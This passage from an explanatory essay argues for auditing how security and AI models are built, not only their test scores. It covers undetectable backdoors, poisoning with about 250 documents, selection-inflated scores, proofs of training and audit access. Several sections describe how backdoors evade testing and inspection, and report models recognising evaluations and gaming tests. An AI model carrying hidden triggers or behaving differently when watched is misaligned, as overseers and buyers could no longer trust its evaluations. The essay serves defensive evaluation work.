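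The company should compare the whole systems it would use, including their settings and any added safeguards, because the parts around a model can matter a great deal. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a piece of software, and a set of programs built around a small language model found all of them. Without the specially built parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the software, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two. Likewise, a chatbot's refusal rate without its safety classifiers is a poor guide to how it compares with a rival tested with its own.

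A practical comparison could combine a common test with adapted attacks. The company would run both products on the same new files, on the same days, and have people check a sample of the results from each. It would then give the same attackers an equal budget against each product. If chance could easily explain a difference in the results, the company should treat it as a tie and choose on price, speed or false alarms. Most buyers can run the common test themselves. Adapted attacks take expertise and often access to a product's inner workings, so buyers usually depend on the vendor, or on testers the vendor lets in, to run them.

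## The argument for measuring the modelling process

Buyers who rely on a vendor's test results also rely on how the vendor built the model and ran the tests. An argument for Krasser's suggestion that measurement may extend to this modelling process needs four premises:

1. Output tests, which score a finished model's answers, reach only some of the inputs that an attacker can choose.
2. Some faults leave test scores intact.
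3. A score depends on choices that a reader can't see in the score.
4. Evidence about the modelling process bears on these faults.

If all four hold, anyone judging a model has reason to measure the process as well as the outputs. They don't show that process evidence can replace output tests, which is a much stronger claim. A developer could keep perfect records and still produce a filter that misses a third of new ransomware, and only a test would reveal it. Several common objections to measuring the process refute only the stronger claim.

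The premise about inputs already follows from the limits of sampling. Certificates overcome those limits only where someone can define every change an attacker may make.

### Faults that leave test scores intact

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that trying many inputs and examining a model's inner workings can both fail to reveal a backdoor's trigger, the pattern that makes the model misbehave.

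In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds that it is accurate. But the firm has kept a secret way to get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it can sell this to applicants.

One proof covers the case where the bank can only send applications and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm takes an honest model and adds a component that changes the answer only when certain details of an application form a valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find a single application on which the two models differ, so even a million queries would give the same results as querying the honest model.

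A bank that could read the model's code might notice the extra component. A second proof therefore covers the case where the bank has the complete model and the training data. It applies to two simple learning methods that start from random numbers. The firm runs the agreed method on the agreed data, but plants a backdoor through the way it draws the random numbers. The bank can't tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones, even if the firm hands them over.

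"Undetectable" here means that no method running in a feasible amount of time can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. The proofs assume that the attacker controls the training and that certain problems in cryptography are too hard to solve in that time. The result for full inspection covers only those two learning methods, so it doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large modern network.

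Undetectable backdoors also limit what certificates can do. Suppose a training method produces models that no small change to an input can fool, and suppose someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in models trained this way. Every input to the backdoored model then has a small change that fools it, so no valid certificate can cover that model. If a fast certification method covered the model without the backdoor, anyone could use it to tell the two models apart, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. So no fast method can certify the model without the backdoor either, even though no small change can fool it.

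A defender can sometimes stop a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how large a change to the input the attacker needs. But an attacker who expects the noise can design a backdoor that withstands it, and the noise needed to stop a stronger backdoor may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

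Outsiders can plant backdoors in a model by poisoning a small amount of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for more complex behaviour.

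Poisoning a model may barely change its scores on ordinary tests. In Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, and an unpoisoned model scored 58.3%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much simpler classifiers. On images of handwritten digits, backdoors changed accuracy on inputs without the trigger by at most 1.15 percentage points, yet the triggers almost always worked.

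Tests can also mislead when a model recognises them. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Such a model may behave differently in use, but not necessarily worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models prone to gaming tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The test scores were still informative, because models with better scores tended to behave better in use.

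### How picking the best model inflates its score

A score can mislead even when the model has no hidden fault and the developer reports it truthfully. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that are all right on 90% of cases in the long run, tests each on 1,000 cases, and reports the best score. Chance moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

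If the models' errors are independent, the highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or about 2.4 percentage points. The top model therefore scores about 92.4%, although it is no better than the other 99. A reader who knew only that score would calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90.8% to 94.0%, which excludes the true accuracy of 90%.

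The table gives the expected inflation for other numbers of models, using the same approximation.

| Equally good models tried | Inflation with 1,000 test cases (points) | Inflation with 10,000 test cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

Real models usually share many of their errors, which reduces the inflation. If the correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained were wrong on about 24% of ordinary photographs and disagreed with each other on 16%, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, the inflation in the example would be about 1.6 points instead of 2.4.

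Selecting among versions of a model can also produce a test without failures. A chatbot that gives harmful answers to 1% of requests has about a 0.5% chance of answering 520 requests without a harmful answer. But if a developer tests 100 such versions and their failures are independent, there is about a 42% chance that at least one passes. The developer could release that version and report an upper limit of 0.57% on its failure rate, when the true rate is 1%.

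Testing the chosen model on new cases removes the inflation. On average, the winner of the 100 models would score 90%, whether or not the tester knew about the other 99. Buyers who can run their own test therefore don't need the developer's records for this, but readers of published scores need to know how many models the developer tried and which data guided the choice.

### Ten pitfalls in security research

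*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* lists ten mistakes, one of which is picking settings by their test results. Arp and colleagues looked for these mistakes in 30 papers published at leading security conferences over ten years.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent real traffic |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time |
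| Data snooping | Developers use information they wouldn't have in practice, such as test data or files from the future |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns an accidental clue instead of the task |
| Biased parameter selection | Developers choose settings or thresholds using the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Developers don't compare the model with simpler or existing methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen measure hides something important in use, such as false alarms |
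| Base-rate fallacy | Developers interpret results without allowing for how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself |

Every paper had at least three of these pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping affected 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, a lab-only evaluation or inappropriate performance measures. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found.

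The reviewers often couldn't tell whether the test data had influenced a model's settings, because the paper didn't describe how the researchers had chosen those settings. Arp and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt in such cases, so the counts may be too low. Of the 135 authors they surveyed, 49 replied. All 49 agreed that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and they named 2.8 on average.

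Arp and colleagues then measured how some of these mistakes affect results in four areas of security. In the Android experiment, the detector Drebin missed far more malware once all the apps came from Google's store. The table also covers a second Android detector and the other three areas.

| Task | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious Android apps with Opseqs | Took all the apps from the same store | True positive rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4% |
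| Finding security flaws in code | Compared a neural network with a simpler model | True positive rate was 81.8% for the network and 96.3% for the simpler model, at a false positive rate of 2.9% |
| Identifying who wrote a program | Removed unused code from the test files | Accuracy fell by 48% |
| Detecting network intrusions | Compared a set of neural networks with a traffic-counting rule | True positive rate was 88.2% for the networks and 99.6% for the rule, at a false positive rate of 0.1% |

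A neural network built to find security flaws appeared to rely on accidental clues in its data. For example, 115 of the 116 code samples with a memory block of size 32 had no flaw. The developers had also cut each sample to 50 tokens, or small pieces of code, which sometimes removed the information needed to tell whether it had a flaw. A simpler model found more flaws, even though it had one eighteenth as many parameters and didn't use the full order of the tokens.

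The programs in the authorship test came from a coding contest whose entrants often pasted their own template into every entry. Two identification methods had learned to recognise these templates, including parts that the programs never used. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code and retrained both methods, accuracy was still 6% and 7% below the original results.

The intrusion data were also unusually easy. All harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began, so a rule that counted data packets in each ten-second window could spot the change. Arp and colleagues argue that a high score on these data doesn't justify a complicated detector. They don't suggest that the simple rule would detect a real attack.

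These experiments support the premise that a score depends on choices a reader can't see. But Arp and colleagues measured the damage with further output tests. They needed the data and methods behind the original scores to work out what to test. A buyer with only a finished authorship tool and its accuracy score would have had little reason to test it on code with the unused parts removed.

Research on language models has similar problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) looked for nine pitfalls in 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024. Each paper had at least one, and only 15.7% of the pitfalls present were discussed in the papers themselves. In one experiment, adding 20% of the test data to a model's training data raised its F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. Many developers of large models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether it included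 test data.

Hidden choices may also explain why careful studies disagree. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, considers three comparisons of methods for detecting intrusions. In one, random forests, which combine many decision trees, were 99.9% accurate, and two kinds of neural network were 98% accurate. The other two each ranked a different kind of neural network first. Le argues that the simplest explanation is that the researchers ran their tests differently, because such differences can change scores by more than the gaps between the methods. Le inferred this from the published studies and didn't rerun them under shared conditions.

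### What process evidence adds

Evidence about how a model was made is useful when it is found more often for faulty models than for sound ones. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a backdoor. If backdoored and clean models pass the output tests equally often, a pass leaves the chance at 2%.

Now suppose that an inspection finds a serious weakness, such as training data that strangers could alter, in how 90% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones were made. If the inspection finds no weakness, the odds of a backdoor fall by a factor of eight and the chance drops to about 0.25%. If it finds one, the chance rises to about 8%. The 90% and 20% rates are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would have to inspect the histories of many models, some with known backdoors.

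Records are most useful when the attacker is an outsider who poisoned an honest developer's data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned examples can't hide a trigger as securely as Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The trigger works only if the training procedure learns its rule from the attacker's examples. A defender who can see inside the model and has as many correctly labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

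The proof assumes that the defender already has those examples, and it doesn't provide a way to notice a backdoor. A developer who has kept the training data has an advantage here because the data contains the poisoned examples, although someone would still have to pick them out.

A dishonest developer is a harder problem because they also control the random numbers and the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the developer followed the agreed training procedure. This would block backdoors that depend on doctored random numbers. But producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than training alone. The method suits customers who are only buying computing power, but it doesn't solve the problem for those who also rely on the developer to decide how to train the model.

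Much simpler records help with inflated scores. If the developer reports how many models they tried, a reader can estimate how much picking the best one inflated the score. Dates for the training and test files show whether the developer trained on files newer than those in the test set, and a list of the data used for each decision can show whether the test set influenced the design.

Some developers already use process evidence in decisions about their own models. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the training. The evidence in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview includes monitoring of the training and an overall conclusion about the training process. These examples show that developers find the information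 relevant, but they don't show how well it predicts failures.

### Objections to measuring the process

**Good procedure may not produce good models.** D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, yet some coped much better than others with pixelated photographs. Their training records would be identical apart from the seed, so nobody could use the records to pick the best classifier. Process evidence therefore cannot replace output tests.

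Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 2000, Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter compared 30 software products. Those developed with more mature processes, as rated by a Software Engineering Institute model, tended to be of higher quality. All 30 products came from one large company, and other differences between them may explain part of the result.

Certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A seal is worth most to a site that has trouble earning trust in other ways, so a certifier with lax standards may approve many bad sites. Peer review is also a form of approval, and all 30 papers in the study by Arp and colleagues had passed it.

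These findings don't refute the weaker claim, because some process measures may still predict failures. But they do mean that anyone who proposes a measure has to show that it predicts them. The dates of training and test files are much more directly connected to errors in a score than a general certificate of good management is.

**Developers can falsify records.** In the backdoor example, a clean inspection cut the chance of a backdoor from 2% to 0.25%. If dishonest developers hid half the weaknesses that the inspection would otherwise find, the inspection would find weaknesses in the modelling process for only 45% of backdoored models. A clean inspection would then cut the chance only to about 1.4%. If dishonest developers could make their records look exactly like those of honest ones, the buyer would learn nothing from the inspection.

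Accurate details don't guarantee that the rest of a record is true. Le checked an earlier literature review and found that all 49 of its references were genuine, but its account of study selection was implausible. It reported 400 records found, 200 screened, 150 excluded and 50 included, which would mean that nobody rejected any study after reading it in full. Le didn't use those figures. The case also shows that an inspector can catch a false account by checking whether its parts are consistent.

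Developers can falsify test results as well as records, for example by secretly training on the test. The risk of falsification is a reason to check both, and a later check of the records may deter some developers from lying. But this risk does defeat the stronger claim wherever the developer might be an attacker, because the buyer would be relying on the suspect's own records. Careless developers are less of a problem, because they may record their mistakes without noticing them.

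Developers can end up aiming to pass a checklist rather than to reduce risk. If an inspector asks only whether a developer filtered the training data for poison, the developer can pass by running any filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters and filtering pipelines on three published sets of poisoned data and their clean versions. The shares of poisoned and clean text that got through differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes more of the poisoned text got through. An inspector would therefore learn very little about the risk from a "yes" on the checklist.

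Even an excellent filter may not prevent data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. To get 250 through, an attacker would have to plant about 250,000, a thousand times as many as without the filter. The planted text would still make up only 0.00029% of the training data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

It would be better to plant known poisoned documents and count how many the filter removes. Developers could also tune the filter to those documents, just as they can train a model on a familiar test, so the objection applies to output tests too. It rules out replacing output tests with a checklist, but not using process measurements alongside them.

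Disclosure may help attackers. An attacker can use a list of data sources to choose where to plant poisoned files, and a description of a filter's features to guess what to change in a piece of malware. One reply is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key. Arp and colleagues invoke it when they recommend testing, where possible, against attackers with full knowledge of the model.

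The principle is a good guide for testing but a weaker argument for publishing everything. A malware filter has no key that can be replaced after a leak, as a cryptographic system does, and redesigning it may take months. In the experiments by Li, Akil and Bertino, the attacker with full knowledge of an undefended malware detector did far better than the one who saw only its scores, partly because the two could make different changes. This objection is about who should see the records, and it defeats neither claim, because developers can measure the process and show the details to an inspector without publishing them.

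**One objection is that only results matter to users.** A company hit by ransomware gains nothing from its vendor's careful records. This objection defeats the stronger claim, because a good process can't make up for a filter that fails. It counts less against the weaker claim, because buyers have to choose a model before they see most of its results, and a backdoor may produce no bad results until an attacker uses it.

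However, process measurements may not be worth their cost when results arrive quickly and mistakes cost little, so the argument for them needs a premise about costs as well as relevance. Suppose a backdoor would cost a buyer $10 million, and rejecting a clean model would cost $100,000 in delays. With the invented rates above, and assuming that any replacement has no backdoor, a buyer who rejects every model with a process weakness avoids $180,000 in expected damage but loses an average of $19,600 by rejecting clean models. The inspection is therefore worth up to about $160,000. If a backdoor would cost only $100,000, the expected saving falls to $1,800, which is less than the $19,600 loss, so the buyer would be better off without the inspection even if it were free.

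## What can be measured in a modelling process

A buyer learns little about a modelling process from the vendor's statement that it followed best practice, because almost any vendor could say the same. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a guide by Smith, Martinez and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, rates documentation and access to the developers as helpful but dispensable to assessors. It rates the training data, test data and source code as critical, meaning that assessors can't do the job properly without them. For judging performance, it ranks the training data above the trained model, perhaps because assessors who have the data and code can train the model again.

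### Measurements for each stage

| Stage | Measurement | Fault it can reveal | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Share of last year's real attacks that it covers | The developers prepared for the wrong attacker | Write the threat model after seeing the attacks |
| Data collection | Share of training files with a known origin | Strangers could have planted files | Count a public upload site as an origin |
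| Labelling | Error rate in a re-checked random sample | Wrong labels | Re-check with the tools that produced the labels |
| Splitting | Share of training files newer than the oldest test file | The model learned from the future | Alter or guess the dates |
| Tuning | Number of configurations tried, and the best result for each amount of effort | A lucky winner or an unfair comparison | Leave out failed trials |
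| Testing | Number of times anyone used the final test set, and hours spent on attacks | The test guided the design, or the attacks were weak | Log test runs as debugging, or fill the hours with feeble attacks |
| Fixing | Share of red-team findings fixed and retested | Known weaknesses remain | Block only the exact input that the red team reported |
| Release | Match between the tested system and the shipped one | Customers get something nobody tested | Compare the model files but not the settings |
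| Updating | Time from a new attack to a tested repair | Customers stay exposed for too long | Start the clock late |

Attackers can still poison a model when developers know where almost all of its training files came from. EMBER2024 has about 2.6 million training files. If developers could trace 99.99% of that many, about 260 would remain untraced, which is close to the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a language model. Files from a known source can also be unsafe, since anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal. Developers should therefore also report who could have added or changed files at each source.

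People can estimate label error by re-checking a random sample of the labels. If they find 12 wrong labels among 400, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 5.2%. The re-check needs evidence that wasn't used to produce the original labels. Antivirus products labelled the files in EMBER2024, so scanning the files again with the same products would repeat many of the mistakes. An analyst who runs a file and watches what it does could catch some of those mistakes.

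Smith and colleagues ask assessors to scrutinise how developers tuned a model, and treat a complete lack of tuning as a warning sign. Tuning can inflate the winning score by luck, but it can also bring real improvements, so a comparison is unfair if one method received more of it. Suppose a developer tries four configurations of a new filter, and they score 80%, 84%, 88% and 92% on data set aside for choosing between them. Averaging the best score from every possible selection of two trials gives the best score to expect from trying only two configurations.

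| Configurations tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 89.3% |
| 3 | 91.0% |
| 4 | 92.0% |

If the developer tried only one configuration of an older filter and it scored 90%, the new filter's 92% doesn't show that its design is better, because the new filter would be expected to score only 86% with one trial. A developer who hides bad trials makes the new design look better at every level of effort below the maximum. Computing bills are a rough check, because 400 trials usually cost far more than 40.

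The share of red-team findings that have been fixed depends on what counts as a fix. Suppose a red team reports 40 weaknesses and the developers change the model to deal with 36 of them. The testers confirm 30 of these fixes by repeating the original attack, and 20 of them also block new variants of the attack. The developers could report 90%, 75% or 50%. The 50% figure is the most useful, because an attacker can vary the input too.

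Measuring repair time requires a rule for unfinished repairs. If a vendor has repaired its model against eight new attacks in three days each but has left two others unrepaired for 90 days, the average over finished repairs is three days. Counting the two open cases at their current age raises the average to about 20 days, and it will keep rising until the vendor finishes those repairs.

At release, developers can compare hashes of the tested and shipped files. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker could change the threshold in a configuration file and leave the model alone, so the comparison should include settings as well as the model.

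### Rebuilding the model

The most direct way to check a training record is to follow it and see whether it produces the same model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls the necessary record a training transcript. It contains the settings, the data in the order the developer used it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating an entire large training run would take as much compute as the original, so a verifier repeats only selected segments.

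The result will seldom match exactly. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, explain that ordinary computer arithmetic can round numbers differently on different hardware, so the same training can produce slightly different models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore allow a tolerance. Let W₀ be the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) at the start of a segment, W₁ the weights that the developer recorded at the end, and W′ the weights that the verifier gets by repeating the segment. The reproduction error is

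‖W′ − W₁‖ / [(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖) / 2]

where ‖…‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If both versions moved a distance of 40 from the start and ended up 2 apart, the error is 5%. The segment passes if the error is below a limit ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. A looser limit causes fewer false accusations but lets more cheating through.

Repeating a segment of training can expose undeclared data if the verifier picks a segment that used it. Choi and colleagues also devised tests that cover every segment and need less computing, as little as 1.3% of the amount used in the original training. Language models do unusually well on text they have just trained on, so a verifier can detect that a developer skipped data it claimed to have used. These tests don't detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to try. Even with both methods, a developer could add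 a small amount of data, including a backdoor, without being detected. The developer also has to show the verifier the data and the weights.

A verifier could fully rebuild a small malware filter and compare its answers with the original's. Several honest rebuilds can show how much disagreement to expect. If five of them each disagree with the original on about 1% of files, a rebuild that disagrees on 6% needs an explanation. But if the vendor added a backdoor outside the recorded process, the original and the rebuilt filter could still agree on all ordinary files. The buyer could avoid that backdoor by using the rebuilt filter, but not a backdoor contained in the recorded data or code.

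### Signed records and proofs of training

Developers can make their records hard to rewrite by putting a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Anyone who changes an old entry then breaks the links that follow. A digital signature shows whose key signed an entry, and a copy left with an outsider shows that the entry existed by a certain date. None of these methods shows that an entry is true, because a developer can still record and sign a false statement.

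A proof of training also ties the finished model to the recorded data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that does this while the model is training. For each update to the model, the system works as follows:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the training software's internal state and the next batch of data.
2. The developer's computer performs the update, and the system records fingerprints of the result.
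3. The system uses these records to make a random choice about whether to check the update. It checks about 1% of updates, and the developer can't know which ones in advance.
4. For a chosen update, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared code on the declared data and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one.

Without repeating any training, a verifier can then check the chain, confirm that it contains the finished model's fingerprint, and check whether a given piece of text was in the training data. The fingerprint is fast to compute because it covers only part of the information in the weights. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but the system detected every change they report.

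For a language model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data for a poisoning attack. In those experiments, the changes were spread evenly over the training run. If a developer cheats in k updates and the system checks each with a probability of 1%, the chance of checking at least one of them is

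1 − 0.99ᵏ

If 250 undeclared documents are spread across 250 different updates, the chance that the system picks at least one of those updates to check is 92%. If the developer packs the documents into ten updates, the chance falls to about 10%, though the poison might not work as well that way. Checking more updates would raise the chance but slow down training. The developer can't restart whenever the system picks a bad update, because an abandoned run counts as a failure.

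The practical version depends on a signing program whose code is deliberately hard to read. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter this program, even though it runs on the developer's own computers. Anyone who broke this protection could sign false records. The experiments stopped at 2 billion parameters. The system doesn't verify how anyone scored the finished model, and a developer could train 400 models honestly and present the certificate for the one that happened to score best. If an outsider poisoned the data, the certificate would correctly show that the developer trained on that data, but this helps only once somebody knows which files are poisoned.

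Zero-knowledge proofs don't need a hidden program. They use cryptography to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Melissaris and colleagues built one for boosted trees, a method common in fraud detection that combines many small decision trees. The developer publishes values that commit them to a dataset and a model without revealing either. The proof then shows that running the standard training procedure on that dataset produces that model. It only has to confirm that each branch of a finished tree was the best available, which is easier than growing the tree again.

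Proving a model with 100 trees took between 19 and 53 minutes on a fast local network and required sending 52 to 154 gigabytes between the two sides. The largest proof covered 40,000 examples, compared with about 2.6 million in EMBER2024's training set. The method also requires a modified version of the training software, handles only two classes, and needs the verifier to take part.

Training is much harder to prove for large language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would therefore take about one and a half to three days. Secure hardware is faster, but the verifier then has to trust the manufacturer.

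Some proofs of training cover less than their name suggests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a model reaches a claimed score on stated text, but not what data the developer trained it on. By contrast, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that a committed model came from a committed dataset. Auditors can later request calculations on either, so they could, in principle, learn what share of the training files came from approved sources without seeing the files.

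### Audits, drug trials and aircraft

Proofs of training don't show whether the developers chose a sensible threat model or fixed what the red team found. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposes an internal audit that follows a product through five stages, each with its own documents.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the purpose and possible harms | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
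| Mapping | Find out who built what, and begin listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records | Checklist, descriptions of the data and models |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the original aims | Plan for fixing problems, design history file, final report |

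The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must document each stage of development, and it lets an auditor reconstruct important decisions. Raji and colleagues designed their audit to check a company's ethical principles, and illustrated it with two invented products, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool for screening child-abuse reports. A malware filter's design history file could hold the threat model, tuning log and red-team findings. Auditors may ask developers to write missing documents afterwards, but documents written then are weaker evidence than records made at the time.

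The comparison with medical devices fails because device makers work from written requirements through planned stages, while AI developers often work in quick cycles and may never write down the requirements a model should meet. AI developers also can't trace one requirement to one part of the model, since changing any of the data can affect all of its behaviour. Internal auditors also share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge.

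*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) suggests testing AI security tools in four phases, like those used for vaccines. In the first, experts examine the design and run small tests. In the second, the tool faces known attacks in a laboratory. The third is a large trial in realistic conditions, with honeypots (undefended computers set up to attract attackers) in place of a placebo. In the fourth, after release, the vendor monitors the tool and may have to recall it.

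Begoli's team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had already done work resembling the early phases. They interviewed a few dozen companies about their designs, but salesmanship often got in the way, which persuaded them that testing was necessary. One later test used 100,000 files, and another used hundreds of attack campaigns against a simulated network. They had not yet run the trial with honeypots.

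Begoli and colleagues present vaccine trials only as an inspiration. They note that nobody can list every possible attack, and that contracts and money already spent make a recall difficult. Another difference is that a vendor may update a malware filter many times during a trial, while a vaccine's recipe usually stays fixed. Viruses evolve, but attackers can also buy the filter and practise against it. Patients in a blinded trial don't know whether they received the placebo, while an attacker may notice that a honeypot has no defences and behave differently. The difference between attacks on honeypots and on protected computers may therefore not measure the tool's effect.

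The tools used in a modelling process could also be checked, as they are in avionics, the electronics used in aircraft. At NIST's 2021 workshop, Chuck Howell of the research organisation MITRE described tool qualification, which requires the tools used to develop and test avionics to be fit for purpose. Howell said that tools for explaining a model's decisions often prove inadequate when people examine them closely.

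Developers could apply the same idea to the tools behind their process measurements. To check a program that finds near-copies of training files in the test set, they could plant 100 known copies. If the program finds 80 of these and reports 500 others, the test set probably contains about 625 copies besides the planted ones, assuming that the program raises no false alarms and the planted copies are typical. Red-team campaigns against models with known weaknesses test attack programs in the same way.

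This works less well for machine learning than for aircraft because the correct result is often unclear. Michael Hind of IBM Research told the same workshop that engineers can often define the unusual cases for traditional software but often don't know them for machine learning. An attack program that passed last year may be useless against this year's defences. Training software can also work correctly and still produce a backdoored model from poisoned data.

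### Two vendors with the same score

Suppose two vendors each report that their malware filter catches 95% of 2,000 recent malicious files at a false positive rate of 0.01%. A buyer asks both vendors for records of their modelling process.

| Record | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Training files with a known origin | 98% | 60% |
| Wrong labels in a re-checked sample of 400 | 4 | 24 |
| Training files newer than the oldest test file | None | Unknown (no dates kept) |
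| Configurations tried | 40, compared on separate data | 400, compared on the test files |
| Time spent attacking the filter | 400 hours | 20 hours |
| Weaknesses fixed and retested | 27 of 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time to a tested repair | 4 days from the first attack | 2 days from the first complaint |

B's score is probably too high, because B used the test files to choose among 400 configurations. If all 400 were equally good and their errors were independent, luck would add about 1.5 percentage points to the best detection rate. The gain would be about 1 point if the errors overlapped as much as those of D'Amour's image classifiers. The missing dates could matter far more, judging by how much the Android detector Drebin's performance dropped in time-ordered tests.

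B fixed every weakness it found, but this is less impressive because it searched for only a twentieth as long as A and found a sixth as many. B found more per hour, which might mean that its filter has more weaknesses left, or only that the easy ones are found in the first 20 hours. The repair times aren't comparable either, because an attack may go unnoticed for weeks before a customer complains.

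A's records don't show that its filter is safe. If A trained on 2 million files, the 2% without a known origin amount to 40,000, which could easily include a few hundred poisoned ones. A may also have exaggerated the 98% figure. To check, the buyer could pick 50 training files at random and ask A to trace them. About one should fail if the true share is 98%, and about ten if it is 80%. B's records are unflattering, so the buyer has less reason to suspect B of inventing them.

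The buyer can check whether B's score is inflated by running both filters on the same new files at the same false positive rate. If B then catches 94% and A catches 90%, B is better at stopping ordinary malware, regardless of the records. The test still wouldn't reveal a backdoor or show how well B would withstand a determined attacker. A buyer worried about targeted attacks could reasonably choose A despite its lower detection rate, or buy B only after its vendor traces the training files and pays for another 380 hours of attack testing.

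## Who inspects the process and what they may see

Few buyers could trace a vendor's training files or check its tuning log themselves, and most vendors would not let every customer try. An outside auditor can inspect these records for many buyers and publish a conclusion while keeping the records private. How far buyers can trust that conclusion depends on what the auditor saw and who decided what the auditor could see and publish.

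### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by what it allows an auditor to do. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor train the model further and examine its internals, including its weights, its gradients and the intermediate values it computes from an input. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developers built and use the system, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

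Suppose a chatbot refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test. An auditor with black-box access can confirm the refusals and try other attacks, by hand or with programs that need only the outputs. A single success would prove a weakness exists. But black-box access doesn't let the auditor study the system's parts separately, so the auditor can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the answer.

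With white-box access to both the model and its filter, the auditor can test the model without the filter and use gradients to search for attacks more efficiently. The auditor can also train the model further to check whether its refusals hide an ability it still has. If the model gives working instructions for a weapon after a little extra training, the developers trained it to refuse but did not remove the knowledge. That matters if an attacker might steal the weights or customers can train the model themselves.

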